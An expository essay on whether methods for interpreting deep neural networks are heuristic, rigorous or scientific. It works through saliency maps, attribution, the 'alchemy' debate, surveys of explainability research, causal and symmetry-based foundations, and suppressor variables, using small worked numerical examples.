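# Heuristic and scientific ways of interpreting deep neural networks

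## Neural networks, their explanations, and the complaint about rigour

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer sets those numbers by working through examples and correcting its errors in small steps, and the finished function can label photographs, clean up a noisy signal or continue a piece of text. A network is deep if it has many successive layers of calculation. Because the numbers aren't chosen by hand, nobody can readily say why a given input leads to a given output. Researchers have therefore devised many methods of interpretation to show what a trained network responds to and how it works.

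Critics have complained for about ten years that many of these methods are heuristic, meaning that people adopt them because the results look plausible or turn out to be useful, without stating a claim that anyone has proved or tested. Some critics want interpretation to look more like physics, where a phenomenon counts as explained once somebody has derived it from equations that have survived tests. Judging either the complaint or the remedy requires knowing what a network is, which takes only a little arithmetic.

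### A network as a formula

The plainest kind of network, the fully connected feed-forward network, alternates two operations. It multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights (a matrix), and it passes each of the results through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. Then it does both again with the next matrix, for as many layers as it has. Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2019), in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, write the whole of it in one line:

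y = Fₙ Wₙ Fₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ F₁ W₁ x

Here x is the input, y is the output, each W is a matrix of weights, and each F is an activation function. The calculation runs from right to left. Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, at each layer, but this is equivalent to adding one extra input line and changes nothing essential.

A network with two inputs, two inner units and one output is small enough to compute by hand. Let W₁ have the rows (1, 1) and (2, −3), and let W₂ be the single row (2, 1). Let F₁ keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, which is a common choice in practice, and let F₂ leave its number unchanged. For the input (1, 2), the first row of W₁ gives 1·1 + 1·2 = 3 and the second gives 2·1 − 3·2 = −4. F₁ keeps the 3 and turns the −4 into 0. These inner values, 3 and 0, are the network's activations. W₂ then gives 2·3 + 1·0 = 6, which is the output.

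The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. At (1, 2) the second inner unit is off, so the network computes 2(x₁ + x₂) near that point, and the gradient is (2, 2). At (2, 1) the two rows of W₁ give 3 and 1, so both units are on, the output is 7, and the gradient is (4, −1). A small increase in the second input therefore raises the output at (1, 2) and lowers it at (2, 1), even though the weights are the same.

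Training applies the same calculus to the weights. Suppose the right answer for (1, 2) is 5, but the network outputs 6. Half the squared error, a common measure of loss, is then 0.5. The chain rule gives the derivative of that loss with respect to each weight, which is 3 for the first entry of W₂, 2 and 4 for the top row of W₁, and zero for the rest, because the second inner unit is off. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its derivative. With a step size of 0.01, W₂ becomes (1.97, 1), the top row of W₁ becomes (0.98, 0.96), and the output for (1, 2) falls from 6 to 5.713. Real training repeats this over many examples. Amey and colleagues describe much of it as "just regression using the chain rule".

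They also explain why inspecting the trained weights reveals so little. The inner units, unlike the inputs and outputs, have no meaningful order. Swapping the two rows of W₁ in the example, and the two entries of W₂ to match, leaves every output unchanged. Training starts from random weights and nothing in it places related units next to each other, so the matrices come out scrambled.

### Attribution, probing and mechanistic interpretability

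Attribution methods give each input feature a score meant to express how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map, and many methods for making one start from the gradient. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes saliency maps as among the dominant forms of explanation in computer vision.

Probing instead examines the network's activations. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations of its inner units, and uses them to train a small second model to predict some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural. If the prediction succeeds, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

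Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal features, and circuits of connected features, that produce a particular behaviour. They often test a proposed circuit by switching parts of it off. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's outlook as a kind of scientific realism, which supposes that there is one true algorithm inside the network to discover. Finding that algorithm is a much more ambitious goal than scoring pixels, and a claim to have found it needs stronger evidence.

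The families contain many different methods. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should put foundations ahead of ad hoc methods, includes a survey in which 34 responses listed 40 distinct methods. Attribution alone received 24 mentions, spread over 16 methods. The paper also finds no agreed formal definition of a feature-based explanation, and hence no agreed way to tell which of these 16 methods are good.

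### An undefined word

Lipton (2016) had already raised this objection in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He noticed that papers kept calling some models interpretable and others not, but few defined the term. He reasoned that either everyone shared an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and claims that used it had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the latter.

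Part of the trouble was that people wanted interpretability for different purposes: to trust a model, to find causes in the data, to know whether the model would carry over to new conditions, to inform a decision, or to check for discrimination. An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. The explanation "asthma lowers the predicted risk" would describe the model correctly but badly mislead a doctor who took it as a statement about asthma.

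He also distinguished two things that the word covered, transparency and post-hoc explanation. A model may be transparent in that a person can step through the whole calculation, can attach a meaning to each part, or has guarantees about how training will turn out. A post-hoc explanation conveys something useful about a prediction without showing the mechanism. These distinctions weaken the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A person can step through the two-unit network above, but not a linear model with thousands of engineered inputs. Even a single weight in a linear model can be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy.

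Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, and Lipton warned that they are local, so changing one pixel may produce a very different map. The hand-worked example shows how this can happen: between (1, 2) and (2, 1), an inner unit switched on and the second score changed sign. Lipton also worried that the designers of post-hoc methods might, deliberately or not, optimise for explanations that satisfy people. He compared the designers to admissions officers who cite "leadership" for decisions that track race or gender. He asked only that anyone who claims interpretability fix a definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation state its objective and give evidence that it meets that objective.

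*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) examined what counts as evidence that a model is interpretable. Google Scholar by then listed more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years, and researchers typically judged success in one of two loose ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as lists of rules, and looked for the best model in that class. Both approaches rely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim granted that first impressions matter to some extent, because explanations are meant for people. But this standard cannot settle ordinary comparisons, such as whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with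 a few typical examples. They noted that in privacy and fairness, rigorous work had followed once researchers wrote down formal criteria.

They proposed three kinds of test. The most demanding gives explanations to the people who would use them, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do their job better, with explanations written by humans as the baseline. A less demanding kind gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from the input and the explanation. The least demanding involves no people and scores the explanation by a formal proxy such as sparsity, which is appropriate mainly where experiments with people have already validated the proxy. Rigour here means a measured benefit to people. That standard is harder to meet than it sounds, but it differs from asking whether the explanation agrees with what the network computes, since a doctor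 might well diagnose better with the help of an explanation that is false of the network. The prediction task comes closest to testing that agreement.

### Alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, brought a broader version of the complaint to a much larger audience. Accepting the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, he said that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. He was criticising how networks are built more than how they are interpreted. Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, a 2018 news article in *Science*, summarised his charge that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and that they lack rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another. Hutson distinguished this from the "black box" problem of explaining how a particular system reached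 its conclusion.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, found the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics. He thought that blaming the field for its missing theory was like blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who founded its theory. Theorists, he said, prefer simple phenomena and take on complicated ones only once they have practical importance. He thought that demanding theory first had already done harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years because the networks had no guarantee of convergence, even though they worked. They had turned instead to weaker methods about which they could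 prove theorems, which he compared to looking for lost keys under the street light.

The two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help"; he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experts knew by feel. Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht then explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that the most important part of rigour, for them, was better experiments rather than more mathematics. They meant controlled experiments like those in physics, as opposed to "trying things until they work". They also reported that one of the three examples of unstable training in their own slides was due to a software bug, in which a change in rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero. They maintained that the other two examples held, and that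 just changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers could send gradient descent to a very different solution.

LeCun's historical argument is persuasive about networks but much less so about explanations of them. Engineers can improve a steam engine or a classifier without a theory because they can check whether the engine pumps water and whether the classifier gets its test images right. Explanations have no comparable test. A heat map that highlights the dog in a photograph looks equally convincing whether or not the network relied on the dog, so a designer who keeps the maps that look right is selecting for appearance. Designers need a definition of error before they can improve explanations by trial and error.

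*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) made roughly this demand of interpretation itself. By then researchers had found technical faults in several popular methods and had repaired or replaced many of those methods. The paper argued that the field should also examine the habits that had allowed the faults. Progress since has been uneven. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rated four common families of method on whether their claims can be falsified, whether others can reproduce them and whether they predict anything. It found that none currently meets all three criteria.

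Amey and colleagues, who are chemists at the University of Southampton, wrote that some techniques of explanation are variations of "poke it with a stick and see what happens". Differentiating a network with respect to an input fits this description, because it measures how the output responds to a small change in that input. The gradients (2, 2) and (4, −1) are exact measurements of this kind, but they describe what the network does near one point without showing how it does it. The chemists still recommend using existing empirical methods first, to establish the role of each layer, and then working out the details from the weight matrices, as they did for a small network of their own. In the version they published in 2021, they compared this work with an old idea of science, which is to find laws, test them and use them to predict. Within that school, they wrote, black-box networks "amount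 to blasphemy", but people use them anyway because they work.

### Known equations, unexplained outputs

A field is not alchemy just because its theory is incomplete. Medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete theories, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes, and nobody calls them alchemical. Researchers in those fields even have to infer the underlying laws from observation, whereas anyone who studies a neural network knows them from the start.

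Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four things that define a deep learning system: an architecture, a set of data, a task and a learning rule. The hand-worked example had all four: the formula with its two matrices, the pair of (1, 2) and 5, the squared error, and the step of 0.01 against the derivative. They are just as explicit in a large network, and an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient at every moment of training. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", they write. They see complexity as the obstacle, because a great many quantities interact nonlinearly and nobody has found a simple description of the data that shape them.

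Calling a neural network a black box is misleading in one respect, because anyone with the weights can repeat its calculation exactly. For the two-unit network, the calculation 6 = 2·3 + 1·0 may be enough of an explanation. The same kind of formula gives the exact output of a network with billions of weights, but it does not help a person understand why the network classified a photograph as "husky".

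## What makes a method heuristic, rigorous or scientific

Since an exact formula can explain so little, inexactness can't be the only problem with heuristic explanations. The words "heuristic", "rigorous" and "scientific" apply to different things rather than marking points on a single scale from guesswork to physics, so a piece of work can have one of these properties and lack the others.

A method is heuristic if people use it because its results seem plausible or useful, and no claim supporting its use has been proved or tested. It may still work very well. A claim is rigorous if somebody has stated it precisely and proved it from stated assumptions. An explanation is scientific if it derives a phenomenon from general regularities or mechanisms and makes predictions that could fail. This definition of rigour is narrower than that of Doshi-Velez and Kim, who asked for a measured benefit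 to people, or Rahimi and Recht, who mainly wanted better experiments. Under it, a claim supported only by good experiments is well tested but not rigorous.

Whether a method is heuristic, rigorous or scientific depends on the claim as well as the calculation. At the input (1, 2), the two-unit network has the gradient (2, 2). We can prove with the chain rule that a small increase in either input raises the output by twice that amount. Someone might also conclude from the equal numbers that both inputs were equally important to the answer, 6. Without a definition of "important", we can't prove or refute that conclusion, so anyone who relies on it is using the gradient heuristically.

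### Tested but unproved, proved but beside the point

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a network's loss falls as the network, its training data or its computing budget grows. Suppose the loss falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in the number of weights. If an engineer measures a loss of 2.5 at ten million weights and 2.0 at a hundred million, the law predicts 1.6 at a billion, and a measurement of 1.9 would count against it. Once people have tested such a law, it is no longer heuristic. It isn't rigorous either, because the engineer fitted the curve to data instead of deriving it from the architecture and the learning rule. It is half complete as a scientific explanation, because its predictions can fail but it doesn't explain the fall in loss by anything more general. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were in much the same position before Newton derived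 them from gravitation.

Attribution scores provide the opposite case. For the same two-unit network at (1, 2), multiplying each input by its entry in the gradient gives scores of 1·2 = 2 and 2·2 = 4, which add up to the output, 6. At (2, 1), the scores are 2·4 = 8 and 1·(−1) = −1, which add up to the output there, 7. The sums match because the network has no biases and its activation functions either keep a number or replace it with zero. Near almost any input, such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the gradient lists the weights, so the scores divide the whole output among the inputs.

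That is a theorem, and some attribution methods are based on lists of similar properties, called axioms. But suppose a user wants to know what the output would have been without one of the inputs. Setting the second input to zero gives the network (1, 0), and the output is 4. Setting the first to zero gives (0, 2), and the output is also 4. Removing either input lowers the output by exactly 2, although one has twice the score of the other. The theorem is still true, but it isn't about removal, and a user who read the scores as the effects of removal would be wrong about the second input.

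Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, regard explanations as statistics, numbers that summarise a very complicated function much as an average summarises a set of data. A proof can establish what such a number is, but somebody still has to work out how it relates to users' questions about the world. Bordt and colleagues complain that research papers scarcely discuss this.

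### "Heuristic" as a term of mathematics

Mathematicians also use "heuristic" in a more favourable sense, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that looks for ways to detect and correct misaligned AI systems, has tried to make exact. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the estimates that mathematicians make when they have no proof. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to calculate, but mathematicians can provisionally treat the two events as independent and multiply their probabilities. This gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N.

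The estimate can be revised. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 also gives N/(ln N)² pairs, which is completely wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues distinguish these arguments from experiments, since the estimate doesn't come from counting primes. The argument gives a reason to expect this answer, unless there is some structure that everyone has overlooked.

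"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" asks whether a program could reliably evaluate heuristic arguments. A proof checker takes a statement and a proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A "heuristic estimator" would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. The paper lists six properties that a sensible estimator should have. For instance, its guess for a sum should equal the sum of its guesses for the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not change its guess.

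Even these modest requirements rule out some natural estimators, such as one that returns the midpoint of the proven bounds on a quantity. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nothing more can be proved about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) must add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. But the estimator returns ½ for each, which adds up to 2. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they expected that a valid argument would sometimes make even a good estimator's estimate worse.

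A heuristic argument of this kind is not a heuristic method as defined above, because it specifies its quantity exactly and every step except the presumption of independence is a valid deduction. That one step keeps it from being a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the hope of applying such arguments to neural networks, with mathematical explanations replacing verbal ones. A later talk from the project, *Low probability estimation*, describes a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that exploits the underlying structure can estimate it at least as well. The conjecture might serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, and it has the merit that a counterexample would disprove it.

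### Mathematics as decoration

If people admire proofs, authors have a reason to include them whether or not they help. Early in Zachary Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not recommending the practice. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) borrows the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for the result, which is mathematics that obscures or impresses rather than clarifies, often because authors never explain how the formal statements relate to the informal ones.

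Their main example is the spurious theorem, which lends authority to a paper's experiments but doesn't support its main claim. Steinhardt gives an example from his own work, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the learning algorithm he was proposing. A more famous example is in the paper that introduced Adam, a variant of gradient descent that performs well in practice. The paper includes a theorem that Adam converges when the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl). But the paper was mostly about losses without that shape, so the theorem was perhaps unnecessary, and other researchers later found that its proof was wrong.

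Lipton and Steinhardt are just as critical of words that only sound technical. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, attributed the method's success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", a change in the distribution of the activations, but did not specify how to measure this change. By the time later work suggested that the explanation may be mistaken, other authors were repeating it as well known. The paper that introduced dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, handled speculation better. It discussed a likeness to sexual reproduction at length, but in a section labelled as motivation, separate from its findings.

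A theorem is decoration if the main claim is just as well supported without it. For example, the theorem that the scores 2 and 4 add up to 6 adds no support to the claim that the second input mattered twice as much as the first.

### Methods before aims

Michal Moshkovitz and nine co-authors make a broader complaint in *Position*, the 2026 paper whose survey turned up 40 methods among 34 responses. They think the field has worked in the wrong order. Their argument has four premises:

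1. Nobody can judge an explanation without knowing what it should explain, to whom, and for what purpose.
2. Researchers have mostly built methods first and left these aims, and the tests that go with them, unstated.
3. Without stated aims, results don't accumulate, because nobody can say which of two conflicting explanations is better.
4. The field also lacks any outside measure of success that could sort good methods from bad ones in the meantime.

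They conclude that researchers should give priority to definitions and evaluation over new methods, though they don't ask anyone to stop developing methods.

An interpretation needs a purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map adds nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next. In a similar example from Elisha and colleagues, a map that highlights a dog's fur texture may help to explain why a network answered "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", but it is irrelevant to why the network answered "dog" rather than "cat". Someone who doesn't know which question the map addresses can easily misread it.

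A precise aim is not enough, however. Counterfactual explanations aim to find the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. Moshkovitz and colleagues present them as a model of clarity, but point out that such an explanation may be perfectly faithful and still useless, for example if it would require a person to change their age.

They support the claim that methods came before aims with a survey of 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They say the papers are from 2023 and 2024, but their detailed results also include ICLR 2025. They searched abstracts for words such as "interpretable" and used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the papers that were mainly about explainability. The model then answered twenty yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. By its count, 77% proposed a new method as their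 main contribution, but only 11% claimed to contain a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. About 20% claimed to be primarily theoretical, but on closer inspection the theory usually concerned something peripheral to explainability, much as Lipton and Steinhardt would have expected.

These figures are less certain than they look. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the language model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions about individual papers themselves, and agreed with it on 22 of them (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The sample also contained only about one case for each of the twenty questions, so it can't show how well the model recognised formal definitions. If the model was wrong 12% of the time on that question, its errors alone could produce a figure close to 11%. But the gap between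 77% and 11% is too wide for such errors to explain, and a smaller check on papers from two conferences in computer vision and language processing found the same pattern.

A more serious problem is that the language model looked only for mathematical definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical, provided it specifies what the method explains and to whom, so the survey would have missed aims stated clearly in words. It also covered many papers outside the group they criticise. Their argument is about explanations added to a model after training, but the language model put only about a quarter of the papers mainly in that group and classed half as studies of models designed to be interpretable from the start. The survey is good evidence that papers on explainability tend to propose methods and seldom define the goal mathematically, but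 weaker evidence that the researchers had no clear goal.

The survey of users is more direct, but small. Of 43 respondents, Moshkovitz and colleagues set aside nine who used only inherently interpretable models. Most of the other 34 worked in universities, and only six in industry. Respondents could give several answers to each question:

| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
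| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research backed it | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |
| Found the method a significant help | 44.1% |
| Found the method a moderate help | 32.4% |

So about three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful, even though many had no way to check them. This seems at odds with the paper's opening claim that explanations rarely influence real work. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found data scientists enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Both points are reasonable, but they mean the survey can't show whether the methods helped. It does show people using methods heuristically, in the sense defined above, because they found the results useful but often couldn't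 have said whether the results were correct.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider several objections, including some researchers' view that it is too early for foundations because many existing methods are so flawed that theory built on them would be wasted. They answer that foundations could be goals and tests for future methods rather than theorems about existing ones. This is convincing, since we can say what an explanation of a loan decision should let an applicant do even if no method can yet produce such an explanation.

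They have a weaker answer to the objection that ad hoc methods bring practical benefits sooner. They say that principles bring greater benefits in the long run, which may be true, but they don't cite a case in explainability where this has happened. An engineer who finds a bug with a crude heat map, fixes it and confirms that the model has improved has little reason to wait for a more principled method.

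The remaining objection extends LeCun's argument about steam engines, which people built before they had thermodynamics to explain them. Explanation methods could likewise improve before researchers agree on their foundations. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that explainability has no clear signal of progress like the one deep learning had. But deep learning progressed with a good test and no agreed foundations, so their reply supports only the narrower conclusion that explainability needs a good test. They also recommend measuring whether explanations help people debug models or make decisions, so the practical disagreement may be small.

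They also make an exception for research on a model's internals that aims at scientific understanding, since their criticism is mainly of methods that promise to be useful to somebody. This seems fair as far as usefulness goes, because a biologist can study cells without saying which patients the work will help. But a researcher who wants to understand a network still has to make a claim that could turn out false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field so that its explanations must be causal and falsifiable. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists as open questions what it means to understand a network mechanistically and whether one behaviour may have several valid descriptions. Researchers who aim at understanding therefore face much the same problem of definition as those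 who promise usefulness.

### Causes or symmetries

Some researchers have already proposed foundations. Amir-Hossein Karimi of the University of Waterloo thinks the missing standard is causation. In his 2026 preprint, *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, he argues that explanations do have a right answer, and that the true causal model of the system supplies it. A causal model lists the system's variables, gives an equation for how each depends on its causes, and assigns probabilities to whatever comes from outside the system. One can use it to predict the effect of an intervention by replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculating the rest. In the two-unit network at (1, 2), the second inner unit is 0, and forcing it to 1 raises the output from 6 to 7.

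Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions about what produced the data, how the model works, and why it made a particular decision. He then states two theorems, that anyone with the true causal model can answer all six accurately and completely, and that anyone with a different causal model will get at least one wrong.

Karimi's second theorem follows almost immediately from his assumptions. He defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, and he assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. A wrong model must then disagree with the true one on some question, and by definition its answer to that question is wrong. Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and replies that the theorems define an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which people rarely have but constantly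 try to approximate. That is a legitimate use of a theorem. Still, the case for causation would be almost as strong without it, because the case rests mainly on the definition. A reader who thinks that a good explanation is one that helps a doctor will reject the definition, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it.

The standard is most useful for questions about the world. In Lipton's pneumonia example, a causal model would include the aggressive treatment that asthma patients received, and would predict what happens if a hospital withdraws it. The standard is less useful for questions about the network itself, because the network's own formula is already its true causal model. By Karimi's theorem, anyone with the weights can therefore say accurately and completely how the network works. Karimi acknowledges that people cannot comprehend billions of low-level parts, and calls for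 coarser causal models in terms they can follow. But his theorems concern the exact model and give little guidance on which coarser one to choose. He also acknowledges that causal models are hard to find, because several may fit the same observations and the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user instead. It defines a symmetry as a transformation that preserves structure. Its central requirement is that a person can predict the model's output. When the input is translated into the person's terms, their prediction should match the model's output, also translated into those terms.

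Checking this directly is infeasible even for tiny images, because there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, black-and-white pictures of ten pixels by ten. (Barbiero and colleagues say that the checks would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, which is a large overestimate.) They therefore add three more requirements. The model should compress its input to the information that matters for the task, its variables should mean what the person takes them to mean, and it should belong to a class of models that the person can reason about. The last requirement makes interpretability depend on the person. If a model's prediction depends on whether exactly one of two switches is on, a student who can think only in weighted sums can't simulate it, but a researcher who also understands functions with a bend in them can.

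Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize that these four symmetries suffice to define interpretability, but they could be clearer about what would refute this. They respond to the objection that researchers may discover properties the four symmetries leave out by saying that more symmetries could be added. But if more can always be added, the claim that four are enough cannot be refuted. They also take as given the class of models that a person can reason about, although identifying it would require psychology experiments.

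The two proposals lead to conflicting judgements of existing work. Karimi calls mechanistic interpretability a prime example of successful causal discovery, whereas Barbiero and colleagues think it typically yields concepts that don't match human ones and too much information for anyone to use. Karimi allows that saliency maps may suffice for someone only looking for patterns or anomalies, but Barbiero and colleagues disqualify traditional feature attribution because it works with raw inputs such as pixels. There is reason to prefer Karimi's proposal for learning what a system will do under intervention, and Barbiero and colleagues' for following the system's reasoning unaided.

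## What a saliency map computes and what it is taken to show

Karimi and Barbiero's group can hardly settle whether saliency maps are useful without saying what the maps measure. The arithmetic is not in dispute, but problems arise when people interpret the numbers as the answer to a question, because numbers that correctly answer one question can be the wrong answer to another.

### Two formulas

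Let S(x) be the score that a network gives to one class, say "dog", for an image x with pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on. The plain gradient map gives pixel i the score

∂S/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the dog score rises as the value of that pixel alone increases. Another common map, gradient times input, multiplies the rate by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains the difference using a network that detects cars. The gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car. Multiplying the gradient by the input comes closer to explaining the network's score, because a pixel then ranks high only if its value is large and the network responds to it.

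In the two-unit network, gradient times input divided the whole output between the inputs, but biases can spoil this. Take a network with one input that computes 1 − r(1 − x), where r replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is 1, and it would be 0 if x were 0, but the gradient is zero and so both maps give x a score of zero. Researchers call this saturation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write that multiplying by the input can address it, but it doesn't help here, because zero times 2 is still zero. (Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank input, does better.)

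Turning the scores into a picture takes further choices. People have to combine the three numbers for each pixel of a colour image, and many also drop the signs, so a pixel that lowers the dog score looks just like one that raises it.

### Change, use and information

A neural network calculates with every pixel of an image at once, rather than looking at part of it. People usually read a saliency map as an answer to the question "Where does the model look?", and *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, gives this reading. The question needs to be replaced with one that has a checkable answer.

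A user may want to learn at least three different things from a saliency map. One is how a change to the image would change the output, such as whether the dog score would go up or down if a pixel were slightly brighter. Another is what the network uses, meaning what would change the output if it were removed. A third is which parts of the image carry information about the target, the true answer that the network was trained to predict. Unlike the first two, this information is a property of the data, so a statistician could measure it before anyone had trained a network.

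People easily confuse how sensitive a model's output is to a pixel with how much information that pixel carries. A radiologist who sees a bright patch on a saliency map of a chest X-ray is likely to conclude that the patch has something to do with the disease, but the map was computed from how the model's output changes when the pixels change.

### The second microphone

A small example shows how far the answers can come apart. It goes back to work by Stefan Haufe and colleagues in 2014, and this version follows Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Imagine two microphones in a noisy room. One picks up a voice, z, together with the hum of a machine, d. The other stands beside the machine and picks up only the hum:

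x₁ = z + d
x₂ = d

The target is the voice, which is independent of the hum. A network that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the voice perfectly, since z + d − d = z.

Suppose z = 2 and d = 3. The readings are then 5 and 3, and the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1), so the two microphones are equally important in the plain gradient map. Gradient times input gives 5·1 = 5 and 3·(−1) = −3, yet x₂ alone contains no information about the voice. If the machine is louder, with d = 100, the scores become 102 and −100, although the output is still 2.

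Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, a variable that has no association with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model will still use age to correct the blood pressure reading. In photographs, the lighting or the weather could be a suppressor.

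The network does use x₂, and in that sense the map correctly gives it a score. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 2 to 5. Because the network is linear, gradient times input gives the exact effect of removing each reading, which it did not do for the two-unit network.

| Question | Answer for x₁ | Answer for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the output if this reading alone rises by 1? | It rises by 1 | It falls by 1 |
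| What is the output, normally 2, if this reading is set to zero? | −3 | 5 |
| Does this reading by itself carry information about the voice? | Yes | No |

Everything in the table is true, and both sides could accept it. They disagree about which row a user has in mind when a map marks an input as important.

Even in the first row, the effect of changing x₂ depends on how it is changed. Covering the second microphone changes x₂ alone, and the output changes with it, but turning up the machine raises both readings together, and the output stays at 2. Over the whole data set, the output is statistically independent of x₂. Haufe and colleagues think that cases like this cast doubt on the idea of a model "using a feature". That seems too strong to me, since the phrase can clearly mean that the output would be wrong without the feature. But anyone who says that a network uses an input should say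 which intervention they have in mind.

### Stating the problem first

Haufe and colleagues formalize the reading about information as a requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as significantly important is statistically associated with the target. Gradient maps don't have it, because they give a score of −1 to the second microphone, which isn't associated with the target.

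They argue that most proposed uses of attribution depend on this property. Suppose a hiring model puts some weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance at work, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from some other measurement, as the network removes the hum. In the second case, deleting the variable could make the model's decisions depend more on sex. The attribution score looks the same in both cases. A scientist who searches the map for causes of a disease, or a doctor who searches it for something to treat, runs a similar risk.

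The problem extends beyond gradients. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many methods on a slightly more general problem, in which the noise in the two features has an adjustable correlation c. The best possible linear classifier weights the features in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. In one of their illustrations (c = 0.8, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5), the suppressor gets a weight slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only informative feature. Most of the methods they studied gave the suppressor some importance, including integrated gradients and the usual versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit.

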